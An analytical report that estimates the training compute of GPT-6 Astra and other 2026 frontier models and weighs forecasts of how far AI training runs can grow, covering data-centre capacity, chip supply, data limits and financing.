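OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to its first customers on 3 September 2026. The company said it had trained the model on more than 100,000 GPUs at the Stargate site, in its largest training run so far (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, said the company had used these GPUs for pre-training (吕, *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战*, in the Chinese business news service Yicai, 2026).

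OpenAI disclosed little else. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, the interviewer asked whether Astra had a newly pre-trained base and whether OpenAI would give its size or architecture. Brockman said the company was not discussing such details, but he did give the number of GPUs.

Huang gave the same number in a post, though PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* at one point gives it as 100,000 server racks. Each rack holds 72 GPUs, so that would be 7.2 million GPUs. Adjusted for their higher speed, they would have about ten times OpenAI's entire estimated capacity at the end of 2025.

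The length of the run is less certain. Infobae reports 90 to 120 days and a cost of $500 million to $1 billion, but gives no source for the duration. The cost is calculated by multiplying the number of GPUs by the duration and by $2.50 to $3.50 an hour, so it isn't separate evidence. OpenAI lists 30 April 2026 as Astra's knowledge cutoff, so training continued after that date, and the model was released about four months later. These dates are consistent with Infobae's duration but don't confirm it, because a developer can add recent data late in a run.

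For 100,000 GPUs, the possible totals are:

| Speed of each GPU | 90 days | 120 days |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's average rate | 3.3 × 10^26 FLOP | 4.4 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 40% of the 16-bit peak | 7.8 × 10^26 FLOP | 1.0 × 10^27 FLOP |
| 40% of the 8-bit peak | 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP | 2.1 × 10^27 FLOP |

A reasonable central guess is that Astra used about 10^27 FLOP in total, though the true figure could be two or three times higher or lower. The central guess is about twice the compute used for Grok 4, but the low end of the range is less than Grok 4 used.

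In September 2025 Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more training compute than GPT-4.5, and the prediction held. Every figure in the table is above Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP for GPT-4.5, and the middle row is four to five times as high. At 40% of its peak 16-bit speed, Astra's cluster would have passed GPT-4.5's estimated total in 24 days. Estimates based on the hardware alone leave some doubt, because GPT-4.5 may have taken as much as 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP. But OpenAI knows both totals and calls Astra's run its largest. The prediction could still be wrong only if OpenAI was ranking its runs by number of GPUs and the slowest case in the table was also close to correct.

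It is harder to tell whether Epoch AI was right that the growth of post-training would lead OpenAI to scale up pre-training too. Clark's remark confirms that OpenAI put its new GPUs into pre-training, whereas xAI had used the extra compute for Grok 4 on reinforcement learning. But OpenAI has not published how it split compute between the two stages, and it may have scaled up pre-training simply because Abilene was ready.

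### xAI, Google and Meta

xAI, now part of SpaceX and called SpaceXAI, gives out parameter counts more freely than its rivals. In June 2026 it announced that Grok V9-Medium had finished training with 1.5 trillion parameters, about three times as many as the model it was then offering, according to Tech Times' *Musk's Big AI Week* (2026). That fits a figure of 500 billion that Musk had given for Grok 4.20.

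V9-Medium probably took less compute to train than Grok 4, so the increase does not imply a record run. If one in eight of its parameters is active, V9-Medium has about 190 billion active parameters. Matching Grok 4's estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP through pre-training alone would then take 440 trillion tokens, nearly 15 times what Microsoft used. Heavy reinforcement learning could make up some of the difference.

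The larger models are better candidates. Musk has said that xAI is training models with 6 trillion and 10 trillion parameters at Colossus 2, its Memphis data centre, where it is also developing Grok 5. If one in eight parameters is active and the models train on 120 tokens per active parameter, the 6-trillion-parameter model would take 4 × 10^26 FLOP, a little less than Grok 4, and the 10-trillion-parameter model would take 1.1 × 10^27. Both figures would be higher with more tokens and lower with greater sparsity. The commenter who estimated GPT-5.5 took Musk's announcement as a sign that no competitor was attempting a much larger model, since xAI depends on scale and would have tried to match it. That inference is weak because xAI may not know its rivals' plans.

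The same commenter argued that Gemini 3, released in November 2025, probably could not rely on Google's TPUv7 chips. These were the first Google chips with enough memory to serve very large models efficiently, but the company is installing most of them in 2026. Their absence would have limited how large a model Google could serve at a reasonable cost. It would not have limited training compute in the same way, since Google could have trained a smaller model on more data.

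Computing capacity gives a rough idea of how much compute could have gone into training Google's Gemini 4 and Muse Wonder, which Meta introduced in October 2026. Suppose each company had devoted a fifth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates its AI laboratory had at the end of 2025 to one 90-day run, at 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic. Google DeepMind could have reached about 10^27 FLOP and Meta about 6 × 10^26, both above Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. But capacity is a poor substitute for information about a run. Meta trained Llama 4 Behemoth in 2025 with a tenth of the compute calculated for Meta here, although it had far more chips than the run needed.

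### Testing the fivefold trend

If the largest run had grown 5× a year from Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP in July 2025, it would have reached 2.5 × 10^27 by July 2026 and about 5 × 10^27 by December. The 2026 models with the most usable estimates compare with that line as follows:

| Model | Release | Estimated training compute, FLOP | Grok 4 grown at 5× a year, FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | About 10^27, from company capacity | 1.7 × 10^27 |
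| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | About 10^27, from company capacity | 1.8 × 10^27 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 3 × 10^26 to 2 × 10^27, from hardware | 3.2 × 10^27 |

All three fall below the line. If Astra used 10^27 FLOP, it would set a new record, but training compute would have grown only about 1.8× a year since Grok 4. The highest figure for Astra implies growth of 3.5× a year. Reaching 5 × 10^27 FLOP on Astra's cluster would take about 290 days even in 8-bit arithmetic, which is longer than the time from the start of 2026 to the model's release.

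The result depends on Grok 4's training compute, which is uncertain. If Grok 4 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, as the essay *AI in 2025* says, the line passes through 1.9 × 10^27 FLOP in September 2026, just below the highest figure for Astra. Comparing OpenAI's models with each other avoids relying on Grok 4. If OpenAI achieved 40% utilisation, its training compute grew 2.4× to 4.6× a year from GPT-4.5 to Astra, depending on the length of the run and the precision of the arithmetic. This rate is also below 5×, though the upper end is close.

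Larger training runs have therefore probably returned, but they are growing more slowly than before. This roughly matches Epoch AI's prediction that training compute would go back to its old trend, "though perhaps not for long". It fits much less well with the view that GPT-5 marked the end of larger runs. Epoch AI found that most state-of-the-art models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. Astra probably used almost 50 times as much as GPT-4.

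Epoch AI's dashboard still showed a growth rate of 5× a year in November 2026. This is consistent with the slower recent figures because the rate is an average since 2020, which one or two slower years hardly change and which excludes models without a compute estimate.

### How missing disclosure can look like a pause

In September 2026, the month OpenAI released Astra, Epoch AI still named Grok 4 as the largest known training run. A larger run can replace it only if there is a published estimate of its compute. OpenAI gave no FLOP figure for Astra, and Epoch AI's method of estimating compute from benchmark scores does not work for reasoning models. The remaining method uses the number of GPUs, the training duration and the utilisation, but OpenAI disclosed only the approximate number of GPUs.

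A chart of such data can easily mislead. Poleg's *Frontier training compute* plots the highest estimate to date in Epoch AI's database for each month up to August 2026, so the line cannot fall unless Epoch AI revises an old estimate. It would be flat after Grok 4 whether developers had stopped enlarging their runs or had carried out several larger ones without disclosing the details. Poleg warns that figures for recent and undisclosed models may change.

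The lack of a published estimate for a larger training run is weaker evidence of a pause when developers rarely reveal enough to make one. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 50% probability that someone carried out a larger run in the past year. If 90% of such runs lead to a published estimate, a year without one should reduce that probability to 9%. If only 30% do, it should reduce it to 41%. Leading developers in 2026 are much closer to the 30% case.

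The models with good data are also unrepresentative. Developers of open models, and newcomers such as Microsoft's group, publish parameter and token counts, while the companies with the largest clusters mostly keep them secret. A plot of only fully disclosed models would show Llama 3.1 405B at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP in 2024 and MAI-Base-1 at less than a fifth of that two years later. That would look like a collapse in training compute at a time when OpenAI was training on more than 100,000 GPUs.

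Epoch AI has dealt with this problem since at least 2024. Its *Large-Scale AI Models* explains that a list restricted to models with known compute would omit notable ones such as Claude 3 and Sora, so Epoch collected unconfirmed models separately. Its forecasts of how many models will pass a given compute threshold are limited too, because they cover only publicly announced, notable models whose compute Epoch can estimate, according to its *Model counts*. If fewer than the projected 30 or so models above 10^26 FLOP appear in the database by the start of 2027, secrecy could be the reason.

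A developer's statement that a run is "our largest" is stronger evidence of growth than any of the capacity estimates. It contains no number, but the company making it knows the totals being compared. OpenAI has a commercial reason to emphasise its scale, and Huang wants to sell more chips, but many employees would easily recognise a false claim.

The AI Futures Project was therefore right to be cautious about its own guess. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 within months of the grading. If the capacity estimate for GPT-5.5 is right, OpenAI was probably already training a model several times larger than GPT-4.5 when the graders wrote that they knew of no such run.

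### Why parameter counts do not settle the question

The research firm Omdia reached a different conclusion by counting parameters. In May 2026 it found that the largest models had grown more than a hundredfold between 2019 and 2021 but only about 5% a year since then, according to BizTechReports' *Frontier AI model growth slows as "small" models scale up* (2026). That rate compounds to about 28% over five years.

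Alexander Harrowell, an analyst at Omdia, linked much of the slowdown to agents. When a model uses tools, ordinary processors do part of the work, which is cheaper than making the model larger. This may help explain recent model sizes, but the slowdown Omdia describes began in 2021, several years before agents were in wide use. The Chinchilla findings of 2022 and the cost of serving millions of users are better explanations for the earlier years.

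The starting year also makes growth look slow. Google's Switch Transformer, published in January 2021, already had 1.6 trillion parameters, but it used only a small part of them for each token, so it took far less compute to train than its size suggests. A series of parameter counts that starts with such a model will look flat even if later models of similar size do much more arithmetic per token.

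Omdia's data is also incomplete. Its analysis came out before Astra and Grok V9-Medium, and OpenAI has not disclosed Astra's parameter count. If Mythos Preview has 10 trillion parameters, as the commenter on *My picture of the present in AI* suggested it might, the largest models have grown by about 40% a year since the Switch Transformer.

Either rate is compatible with rapid growth in training compute, because developers can use most of the extra compute to train on more data. MAI-Base-1 has a fifth of GPT-3's active parameters but took about 20 times as much compute to pre-train.

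## Chips, data centres and the size of the next training runs

OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on about 100,000 GPUs, but the largest data centre now has roughly six times that much computing power. According to Epoch AI, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis has the capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips. At 10^15 FLOP per second for each H100-equivalent, 35% utilisation and 100 days of training, the whole site could deliver:

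1.5 million × 10^15 × 0.35 × 8.64 million seconds = 4.5 × 10^27 FLOP

This is nine times the estimate for Grok 4 and four to five times the central guess for Astra. At the 17% utilisation that Microsoft achieved with MAI-Base-1, the total would be about half as large, and 8-bit arithmetic would double it.

Even a run of this size would fall slightly short of the old trend. If SpaceXAI started one in December 2026, it would finish in March 2027, by which time growth of 5× a year from Grok 4 would have reached about 7 × 10^27 FLOP.

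### Why a developer may not use a whole site for one run

ServerNews' *Spam и Gun Range* (2026) lists three Colossus 2 buildings that will hold 330,000, 220,000 and 220,000 GPUs, and two more in Southaven, Mississippi, that will add about 420,000. SpaceXAI plans to use one of the Southaven sites for training and the other for inference. If each GPU matches a GB200, the largest building alone could deliver about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days.

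Elon Musk expects the whole group to have 1.2 million GPUs by the end of 2026, or about 3 million H100-equivalents. That would be twice Epoch AI's November figure. His forecast warrants caution because he earlier announced a gigawatt of capacity at Colossus 2 when satellite images showed enough cooling for only about 350 megawatts.

SpaceXAI also rents much of its capacity to other companies. According to its share-sale filing, as reported in *Крупнейший в мире суперкомпьютер Colossus 2 Илона Маска будет обслуживать Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic will pay SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month once all the contracted capacity is available, which it expects by December 2026. At $3 an hour for each H100-equivalent, that would rent 1.4 million of them, nearly as many as Epoch AI counts at Colossus 2. The true number is probably lower, since Epoch AI suspects that Anthropic pays a large premium, and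 the contracts also cover the older Colossus 1. But SpaceXAI could not use all its chips for its own model without breaking its contracts. From early 2027, either company can end the Anthropic contracts with 90 days' notice.

A whole-site run is also expensive. At $2 to $3 an hour each, 1.5 million H100-equivalents cost $7 billion to $11 billion for 100 days, about what Anthropic spent on all its compute in the third quarter of 2026. A developer that spent this much on one run would have to give up experiments or turn away customers, who want more than it can supply. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens grows about 10× a year, while the world's capacity to produce them at a fixed model size grows 3.4×. The demand estimate is rough because it is based on token counts from Google and across the industry, which give little information about the size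 of the models people use.

### Training across several sites

A developer that needs more computing power than one site can supply can train a model at several sites at once. Each site keeps a copy of the model, processes different text, calculates how the parameters should change, and sends the result to the others. The sites then average their results and begin the next step with identical parameters.

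When a training run is split across sites, each step has to wait for the slowest site and for the data to arrive. If a model has 10 trillion parameters and each requires a 16-bit number, a site has to send 160 trillion bits per step. A link of 4 petabits per second would carry them in 0.04 seconds. In its 2024 study of the limits to scaling, Epoch AI considered links of 4 to 20 petabits per second to be in line with existing trends and expected them to be a smaller obstacle than finding enough power.

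OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several clusters, and Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* names Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as another model trained this way. But connecting sites that a company did not design to work together can fail. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, relays a Bloomberg report that SpaceX ran into delays and mismatched chips when it tried to link Colossus 1 to its other data centres. SpaceX instead rented the site to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month.

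If the links between sites work, a developer's total capacity matters more than its largest site. In a June 2026 schedule, Epoch AI projected that OpenAI's Abilene site would reach 1 million H100-equivalents in November. Two Microsoft sites that OpenAI also uses, in Atlanta and Wisconsin, would add about 1.2 million. Together, the three sites could deliver 6.6 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, although Microsoft needs some of that capacity for itself.

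Few companies outside the United States could attempt a training run this large. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of Colossus 2's capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. A 100-day run there would use about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, less than the estimated training compute for Grok 4.

### Whether fivefold growth can continue

A developer's compute grows roughly as fast as its spending multiplied by the improvement in what each dollar buys. Anthropic's compute spending is growing 4× a year and OpenAI's 3×, while chips deliver 1.49× as much performance per dollar each year:

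Anthropic: 4 × 1.49 ≈ 6× a year

OpenAI: 3 × 1.49 ≈ 4.5× a year

On these figures, Anthropic could make its largest run five times bigger every year without devoting a larger share of its compute to that run, and OpenAI could come close. The calculation assumes that spending keeps growing at its current rate and that chip owners pass on savings to the developers that rent from them. They have not done so in 2026. Epoch AI found that by May the price of a GPU-hour had risen about 30% within the year. If rental prices rose 30% every year, compute would grow only about 3× a year at Anthropic and 2.3× at OpenAI.

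A developer whose total compute grows more slowly than its largest training run can make up the difference by putting a larger share of its chips into that run. If Astra's 100,000 GPUs were GB200s, they made up about 14% of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025, and a smaller share by the time of the run. If OpenAI's compute grows 4× a year and it wants its largest run to grow 5× a year, raising the share from 14% to 50% would cover the difference for more than five years. If its compute grows 3× a year, the same increase would cover the difference for about two and a half years.

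Fivefold annual growth in the computing power of newly sold chips is no longer feasible for the world as a whole. That computing power has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, consistent with spending growing 70% a year and computing power per dollar growing 49%. For it to grow 5× a year with the same improvement per dollar, spending would have to rise 3.4× a year. Epoch AI expects investment in AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion in 2026. Three years of 3.4× growth would take that to about $38 trillion in 2029, roughly a third of today's world output.

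A developer's compute can grow faster than the world's only if the developer takes a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If its compute grew 5× a year and the world's grew 2.5×, its share would double every year, from 10% to 80% in three years. In a slower example from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start at 20% and grow 4× a year while the world grows 3×, and their share reaches about 80% within five years. If the world grew 2.5× a year instead, they would reach that share in three years.

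A single training run can grow faster than the world's compute for longer than a whole company's compute can, because it starts from a smaller share. Astra's chips made up about 1.6% of the world's working compute at the end of 2025. If the largest run grew 5× a year and the world's compute grew 2.5×, that run would use about a quarter of the world's compute after four years. Growth at this rate is physically possible until about 2030, but only for one or two developers, and only if they control much more of the world's compute than any company does now.

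### How long a run can last

Developers have also increased training compute by making runs longer, by about 1.4× a year since 2020. This cannot continue for long, because a developer that starts later can use better chips and methods. Suppose a company wants the best model it can have by a fixed date, and chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate g. A run of length L that uses whatever was available at its start is then worth:

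L × e^(−gL)

The best length for a training run is L = 1/g, where g is the combined rate of progress in algorithms and hardware. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve 3× a year and hardware 1.35×, so g = ln(3 × 1.35) ≈ 1.4 per year and the best length is 8.6 months. Because those rates are uncertain, it could be anywhere from 6.1 to 14.2 months. On trend, the longest runs would reach this limit in May 2027, with a 90% range from August 2025 to September 2029. If nothing else changed, growth in training compute would then fall from 5× a year to about 3.6×.

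If Astra took 90 to 120 days, as Infobae reported, OpenAI could more than double its training compute within the limit just by training for longer. Using all of Colossus 2 for 8.6 months would give about 1.2 × 10^28 FLOP. A developer can also add new chips during a run, so it doesn't have to rely on old hardware throughout. Once a run reaches the limit, further growth in compute would require more chips or sites, as Epoch AI points out.

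Runs may not get that long. If algorithms improved 6× a year, the best length would fall below six months. A company whose rivals release a new model every few months also has a reason to finish sooner than the formula's optimum.

### When larger sites will open

Since August 2024, the record for the largest single site has doubled every seven months, or grown 3.3× a year. In Epoch AI's June schedule, the next sites to take the record after Colossus 2 are:

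| Site (user) | Expected date | H100-equivalents | Run of 100 days at 35% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodnight (Google DeepMind) | October 2027 | 2.0 million | 6 × 10^27 FLOP |
| QTS Cedar Rapids (user not listed) | November 2027 | 3.5 million | 1.1 × 10^28 FLOP |
| Hyperion (Meta) | January 2028 | 3.7 million | 1.1 × 10^28 FLOP |

From Colossus 2 to Hyperion, the capacity of the largest data centre would grow only about 2.2× a year. A 100-day training run at Hyperion, starting the day it reached that record capacity, would have about a quarter of the compute needed to match fivefold annual growth from Grok 4.

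The list may leave out some SpaceX sites, because the company can build faster. A gigawatt site takes about two years to build, so most sites that could open by January 2028 should already be visible, but SpaceX built the first Colossus in 122 days. In *Elon Is Doing It Again*, Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026) report that the company aims to build about 13 gigawatts in 2027. They found 3.6 gigawatts under construction and have identified more than 9 in total. At OpenAI's 2025 ratio of computing power to electricity, 13 gigawatts would hold about 12 million H100-equivalents, but these would be spread over many sites, and SpaceX intends to rent out much of the capacity.

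In 2025, Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argued that larger projects would take longer to build. A company can rent a few thousand GPUs immediately and buy tens of thousands in about half a year. A large data centre takes one to three years to build, and a new chip factory takes four or five. Epoch AI's best guess was that each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year between planning and use. Investors would have to wait longer to see whether one expansion had paid off before funding the next.

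Hyperion is evidence against the pace of that slowdown, because the article expected Hyperion in late 2029 or 2030, about two years later than Epoch AI does now. The argument for a slowdown is stronger for chip factories, which companies cannot build in a few months by converting a warehouse. It also applies more to a developer's total compute than to its training runs. Epoch AI thought developers could keep training compute growing 5× a year for another year or two by giving training a larger share of their total compute.

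### Memory, packaging and chip factories

AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which is fast memory stacked and placed beside the processor, and advanced packaging, which joins the two in one unit. In 2024 Epoch AI identified memory supply and packaging capacity as the main limits on chip production. It still estimated that manufacturers could supply the equivalent of 100 million H100 chips for training by 2030, with a range from 20 million to 400 million.

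Supply has kept up with that estimate so far. By the end of 2025, companies had bought chips equal to about 20 million H100s. If the total grows 2.5× a year, it will pass 100 million in 2027 and approach 800 million by the end of 2029. A training run on the equivalent of 100 million H100s would then need about an eighth of the world's chips. Supply can also rise quickly for a while. Epoch AI found that the Google TPUs Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 had the computing power of 2 million H100s, double that of the second quarter's shipments.

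The evidence for slower growth is weaker. The computing power of newly sold chips grew about 6× a year in 2023 and has grown 2.5× a year since. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown, but it is not statistically significant, and the slowdown may reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, ships in volume.

Chip factories could become the tighter limit later in the decade. A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* estimated in 2025 that AI used only 5–10% of the most advanced production at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most AI chips. AI could therefore expand by taking capacity from phones and computers. Another commenter expected that capacity to run out around 2028, after which AI could grow only as fast as TSMC builds factories. TSMC planned to spend up to $56 billion on expansion in 2026, and customers were still asking for more, according to Scientific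 American's *What is the AI compute crunch*.

### Whether there is enough data

Larger runs also need more text. Vladimir Nesov, who wrote *Slowdown After 2028*, argues that mixture-of-experts models make the shortage worse. Drawing on published experiments, he estimates that a model that uses one parameter in eight for each token trains best on about 120 tokens per active parameter. One that uses one in 32 may need 240. By the 6 FLOP rule, a model with 240 tokens per active parameter requires:

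training tokens = √(240 × training compute ÷ 6)

A run of 4 × 10^27 FLOP would need 400 trillion tokens. Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, held about 240 trillion before 2023, much of it of poor quality, and the largest datasets developers had disclosed contained 36 to 40 trillion. Nesov cites research that found repeating text up to about five times works nearly as well as new text, and up to 15 times still helps somewhat. Five passes over 40 trillion tokens would supply half of the 400 trillion. A run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP would need 1,400 trillion tokens, or 14 passes over 100 trillion, which he thinks would probably not work well.

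Epoch AI was more optimistic in 2024. It estimated that developers would have between 400 trillion and 20,000 trillion tokens by 2030, enough for runs of 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP. The high end depends on images, audio and video being useful to a language model. A commenter on Nesov's post doubted that they would be, because predicting the next video frame is far harder than predicting the next word. Another suspected that huge text collections already repeat the same ideas in different words, which would make further passes over the data less useful than the experiments suggest. Those experiments used datasets of less than a trillion tokens, so neither view has been tested directly.

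Developers can reduce the need for text by spending more compute on reinforcement learning, which uses tasks instead. But pre-training's token requirement rises only with the square root of compute, so if reinforcement learning took half of the 5 × 10^28 FLOP, pre-training would still need about 1,000 trillion tokens. Data is a minor obstacle for the runs that Colossus 2 can support, but could become a serious one at ten times that scale.

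### Paying for it

Anthropic had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue when it announced a $50 billion building programme. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (August 2026) studied how the company could raise the money. It found nearly $50 billion of debt, almost none of which Anthropic had borrowed itself.

Investors agreed to lend $34.5 billion to a separate company created to buy more than a gigawatt of Google TPU systems and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom covers most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported $29 billion. The largest part of this protected debt pays 5.75% interest. The remaining $4.5 billion is unprotected, is repaid last and pays 8.5%. A similar arrangement raised $15.2 billion for five data centres, with conditional support from Google.

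Epoch AI concluded that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth. The Anthropic deal shows that lenders will fund AI on a very large scale, but it is weaker evidence that they trust Anthropic's future revenue, because Broadcom guarantees 87% of the money for the chips. Broadcom and Google both sell to the AI industry, so a collapse in demand would hurt the guarantors at the same time as the borrower. Broadcom and its partners want to extend the arrangement to more than 20 gigawatts by 2028. At the same price per gigawatt, that would cost almost $700 billion, far more than the first deal.

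Anthropic's commitments have since become a concern themselves. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives one estimate of the total, and others range from $518 billion to $807 billion. Anthropic redacted its own figure, and the estimates mix firm contracts with optional spending (IBTimes UK, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*, 2026). Reuters reported that Anthropic must pay about 80% of the $518 billion whether or not it uses the capacity.

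Tom's Hardware calculates that the five largest deals would cost an average of $103 billion a year once delivered. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter, an annual rate of $67 billion. Revenue grew 45% that quarter, and at the same pace the annual rate would pass $103 billion within two more quarters. But growth had slowed from almost 150% the quarter before. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) warns that if demand is nearing saturation, the company could struggle to pay for what it has ordered.

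Shares in CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN, which build data centres and rent out AI computing, fell more than 30% in October as investors became more nervous about debt and costs, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Boasts $16B In H1 Sales Despite $80.7B Net Loss* (2026). The largest technology companies have less spare cash than they once did to replace outside lenders. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that investment by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter.

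Epoch AI's case study came out before this fall, so lenders may no longer offer the terms it describes. The delay between funding and opening a site protects the next round of training runs. Companies have already built Colossus 2 and much of Abilene, and lenders have committed the money for Anthropic's TPU systems. More expensive borrowing would mainly affect sites for 2028 and later that still need financing.

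### Forecasts for 2027 and beyond

In 2024 Epoch AI projected that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would be feasible by 2030. It started from Llama 3.1 405B, at 4 × 10^25 FLOP, and assumed growth of 4× a year. That path reaches 8 × 10^26 FLOP by September 2026, close to the central guess for Astra. Growth of 3.4× a year from Astra would reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2030. Epoch AI expected power to be the first limit and estimated that the run would need about 6 gigawatts. That looked extraordinary at the time, but it is less than half of what SpaceX now says it will build in 2027. The projection covered only technical feasibility and left open whether anyone would pay hundreds of billions of dollars for such a run.

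Nesov's schedule is more specific. He expected the chips at Abilene in 2026 to allow a training run of about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, and a $140 billion system in 2028 to allow one of 5 × 10^28. The first part of the hardware has arrived roughly on time, since the 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips he predicted match the capacity that Epoch AI expected at Abilene by November. OpenAI trained Astra on a fraction of these chips, and a model that used them all could appear in 2027. The 2028 system is further from current plans. It would have the computing power of 15 million H100s, four times that of Hyperion, so a developer would have to link several sites.

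After that, Nesov expects growth to fall from 3.55× a year to 1.4×, because no company could keep multiplying its budget, leaving only better chips to drive growth. Repeating the 2,000-fold increase of 2022 to 2028 would then take until about 2050. Commenters thought this was somewhat too pessimistic. They argued that chip makers could cut their profit margins, but Nesov replied that this would save less than three years. One commenter who started from factory output instead of budgets got 1.56× a year. With Epoch AI's newer figure of 1.49× for chips, repeating the increase would take 19 years instead of 22. All these estimates include a sharp slowdown and assume that AI won't earn enough to pay for still larger systems.

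AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, published in 2025, predicted that the leading company's compute would grow 40-fold by December 2027, to between 15 and 20 million H100-equivalents. OpenAI had about 1.7 million at the end of 2025, so it would need to grow 2.9× to 3.4× a year to reach that range, which is slower than its growth so far. The same group's later *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* predicts slower growth in training compute and the number of researchers. With this slowdown, the projected rise from fully automated coding to superintelligence falls between mid-2028 and mid-2030, rather than between late 2027 and mid-2029. The paper gives no rate for the slowdown, so the training runs of 2027 cannot directly test that prediction.

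| Forecast | What it expected | What it now requires |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | 2 × 10^29 FLOP feasible by 2030 | 3.4× a year from Astra |
| *Slowdown After 2028*, 2025 | 5 × 10^28 FLOP on 2028 hardware, then 1.4× a year | Several linked sites and a $140 billion system |
| AI 2027, 2025 | 15–20 million H100-equivalents for the leading company by the end of 2027 | 2.9× to 3.4× a year from OpenAI's 2025 total |

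Forecasts differ mainly on the years after 2028. Until then, the sites under construction allow the largest training run to grow two- or threefold a year, or faster if developers link sites or train for longer. Nesov expects growth to slow when a training system costs more than $100 billion and the next would cost several times as much. Epoch AI also expects the leading developers' growth to slow once they have taken most of the world's spare compute, unless AI speeds up the economy enough to pay for more.
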